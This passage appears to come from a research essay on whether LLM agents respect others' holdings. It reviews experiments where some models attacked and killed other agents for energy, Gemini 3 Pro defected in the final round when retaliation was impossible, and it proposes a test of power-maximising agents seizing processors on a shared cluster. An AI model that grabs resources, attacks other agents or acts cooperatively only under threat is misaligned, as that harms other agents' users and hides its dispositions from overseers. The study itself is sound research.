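| **GPT-4.1 mini** | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
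| **Claude 3.5 Haiku** | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 100% |

The instructions mention no risk to the attacker, so the victim is in effect a defenceless holder. A respectful agent and a power-maximiser should differ most in this situation. Five of the eight models never attacked, although a power-maximiser that wanted more energy would have. Some agents may have declined for reasons other than respect, since the stolen energy would keep them alive for at most 20 more steps.

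The percentages are imprecise. All are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. GPT-4o would have attacked in five of six trials, and in only one of six after an added sentence told it that it was a player in a simulation game. If that sentence had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 8% of the time. A model that attacks in a third of such situations has about a 9% chance of never attacking in six trials.

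Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but their results don't fit this well, since neither GPT-4.1 nor Claude Sonnet 4 attacked. Their text and table also differ on which prompt stopped Gemini 2.5 Flash from attacking. No one seems to have published a repeat with models released in 2026, so the results may not describe current agents.

Agents attacked much less often when they could lose. In *Emergent Kin-Based Behavior in LLM Artificial Societies*, Moroni, Prefumo and colleagues placed 50 agents run by GPT-4o mini on a grid where they gathered sugar, reproduced and could attack their neighbours. The winner took all the loser's sugar, and the loser died. The agent with more sugar nearly always won, but agents could not see how much their neighbours had.

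Each agent also inherited a number as a marker of kinship and was told that it was more aggressive towards agents whose numbers differed more from its own. This instruction did not reliably make agents hostile to strangers. The average gap between an agent's number and its neighbours' numbers was 0.645 when it attacked and 0.606 when it did something else, and the gap explained less than 0.1% of the variation in attacks.

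Moroni and colleagues also identified the encounters in which an agent with full information would have gained more by attacking than by gathering sugar. Agents attacked in 1.41% of these encounters and 1.03% of the others. They passed up nearly all the profitable attacks, but they didn't know which attacks were profitable, so this could be caution rather than respect for their neighbours' sugar.

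The attacks partly resemble Grafen's desperado effect, in which animals with little to lose fight even when they will probably be defeated. Agents slightly poorer than their neighbour attacked about 0.8% of the time, while those more than 100 units poorer did so about 1.5% of the time. Those more than 100 units richer attacked most often, at about 2.6%. Attacks were also more common where sugar was scarce.

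Agents that survived in this simulation could reproduce, but the simulation did not test selection between respectful and aggressive agents, because all the agents ran on the same language model and the marker that distinguished them had almost no influence on their behaviour. A low attack rate in such a population doesn't show that it could keep out an aggressive newcomer, since a population of Doves in the hawk-dove game never attacks and a single Hawk can still invade it.

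### How much dispositions vary

Because attack rates differ so much between models, it matters which models people use. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. It also changed between versions from the same company, falling from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's smaller models, and rising from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3 among Google's Flash models. Developers' training choices can therefore change a population's behaviour faster than competition between existing agents would.

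An agent's average cooperation rate can hide opportunism. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro behaved as an opportunist would. It cooperated more than half of the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds. If a test stopped before the last round or reported only an overall rate, readers could mistake an opportunist for an agent that cooperates even without the threat of retaliation.

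The exact rates warrant some caution. The most capable models played only against fixed strategies and only once in each condition, whereas the smaller ones also played one another. If a model returns cooperation, its rate will be higher or lower depending on its opponents. The choice of opponents can't explain GPT-5 Nano's low rate, because the model cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after its opponent had cooperated. The trial counts that Affonso gives for the two parts of the study also add up to more than the stated total.

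Two of the 38 games were versions of *chicken*, which has the same structure as hawk-dove. Affonso groups them with two games about communication, and in this group 20 of the 25 models scored below 0.09 on an index of risk-taking. If a low score means that a model rarely fought, a Hawk could easily exploit a population of such models, because fighting does better than yielding whenever fewer than V/C of opponents fight. Neither player owned the prize, so the games did not test whether the models would defend something they owned or yield to an owner.

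Models may also treat agents similar to themselves differently from other agents. Za, Panos and Čuhel found in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* that models cooperated with copies of themselves because they expected the copies to make the same choices. The models cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices they expected to match their own. If this carried over to contests over resources, models from different companies might form groups whose members protect only one another.

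### Experiments on ownership

Experiments with reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error from rewards, have come closer to studying ownership. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), agents could learn to keep others out of part of a shared resource. Agents that became too good at harvesting could exhaust the supply, so learning did not always leave them better off. *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes agents that learn to exchange resources and tolerate theft. Anthropologists use "tolerated theft" for cases where a holder lets others take something because defending it isn't worth the effort.

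Individual learning differs from selection between types. If an agent learns to exclude others, that doesn't show whether a population of such agents could resist a rival that behaves differently.

*Who Owns That?* (2026) evaluates language models' intuitions about ownership. These intuitions matter because the Bourgeois convention, under which owners fight and intruders yield, cannot prevent a fight if both sides believe they are the owner.

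No published experiment seems to combine a signal of ownership, power-maximisers and selection. The main experiments each have some of the necessary parts:

| Experiment | Can agents take what another holds? | Do successful strategies spread? |
|---|---|---|
| Willis and colleagues | No, they share a pool or contribute to a common good | Yes |
| Gupta and colleagues | No, but they can break a limit on catches | No, for language-model agents |
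| Masumori and Ikegami | Yes, by killing the holder | No |
| Moroni and colleagues | Yes, by winning a fight | Agents reproduce, but all use the same model |
| Affonso | No owner in the hawk-dove games | No |

### A direct test

A direct test could use 500 simulated users, each running an agent on a shared computing cluster. A public record would show which agent holds which processors. In each contest, one agent could try to take processors held by another or leave them alone, and the holder could resist or give way. The researchers would set the value of the processors, V, and the loss from a failed fight, C.

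Researchers would need to give the agents separate instructions for the two parts of a non-rivalrous strategy, so that they could change one while keeping the other fixed. One instruction would set whether an agent takes processors that others hold never, only when it gains by doing so, or always. The other would set whether it rents only as many unclaimed processors as its task requires or as many as possible. Researchers would also have to check that agents follow the instructions before applying selection, since Gemini's Selfish strategies in the common pool game were not especially destructive.

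The test of stability would start with 95% respectful agents and 5% newcomers of another type. After every generation, users would compare total earnings over many contests and tend to copy those who earned more. With V = 2, the hawk-dove model predicts these average payoffs for a rare newcomer:

| Setting | Newcomer that always attacks | Power-maximiser | Respectful majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal strength, C = 10** | −1 | 1 | 1 |
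| **Equal strength, C = 1** | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1 |
| **C = 10, one holder in ten visibly defenceless** | −0.7 | 1.1 | 1 |
| **C = 10, newcomer claims 60% of free processors first** | −0.4 | 1.2 | 1 |

When C is 10 and all agents are equally strong, a power-maximiser should behave just like a respectful agent, so the two should do equally well. The power-maximiser should have an advantage if it loses little by fighting, if it can find defenceless holders, or if it reaches free processors first. In the third case, the advantage should disappear if the respectful agents race for free processors just as hard. That comparison would show whether the respectful agents' weakness was their restraint in expanding rather than their respect for others' holdings.

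Chance can also spread a strategy, so the researchers would need many runs. If two types do equally well and no random changes introduce new agents, a type that starts at 5% of the population eventually takes over in about 5% of runs, or about 10 runs in 200. Twenty or more takeovers in 200 runs would be strong evidence that selection favours the rarer type, and none would be strong evidence that selection works against it. The researchers should also start with 95% power-maximisers, because respectful agents might be able to remain a majority but not to spread when they are rare.

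Some runs should hide the record of who holds what. If fights then became common, the record had probably been preventing them. In other runs, the agents could start with the opposite convention, under which holders give way to newcomers. In theory this is just as stable, but language models learn from human writing and may have acquired a preference for owners from it. Neutral labels for the two roles would help to separate that preference from the effect of payoffs. The wording should vary in other ways too, because one sentence about a game may have changed how often GPT-4o attacked.

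Experiments should report each agent's holdings as well as its share of the total. A restrained agent could lose share to rivals that grow faster while keeping every processor it started with, and final shares alone would not distinguish this from having its processors taken.

If each model wrote its strategy once, as in Willis and colleagues' experiments, it would be practical to run thousands of generations. But a fixed program can't find a new way to break in or detect during a contest that a holder's defences have failed. A smaller version of the experiment should therefore let agents choose each action during the contest, with working but isolated accounts to protect and attack.
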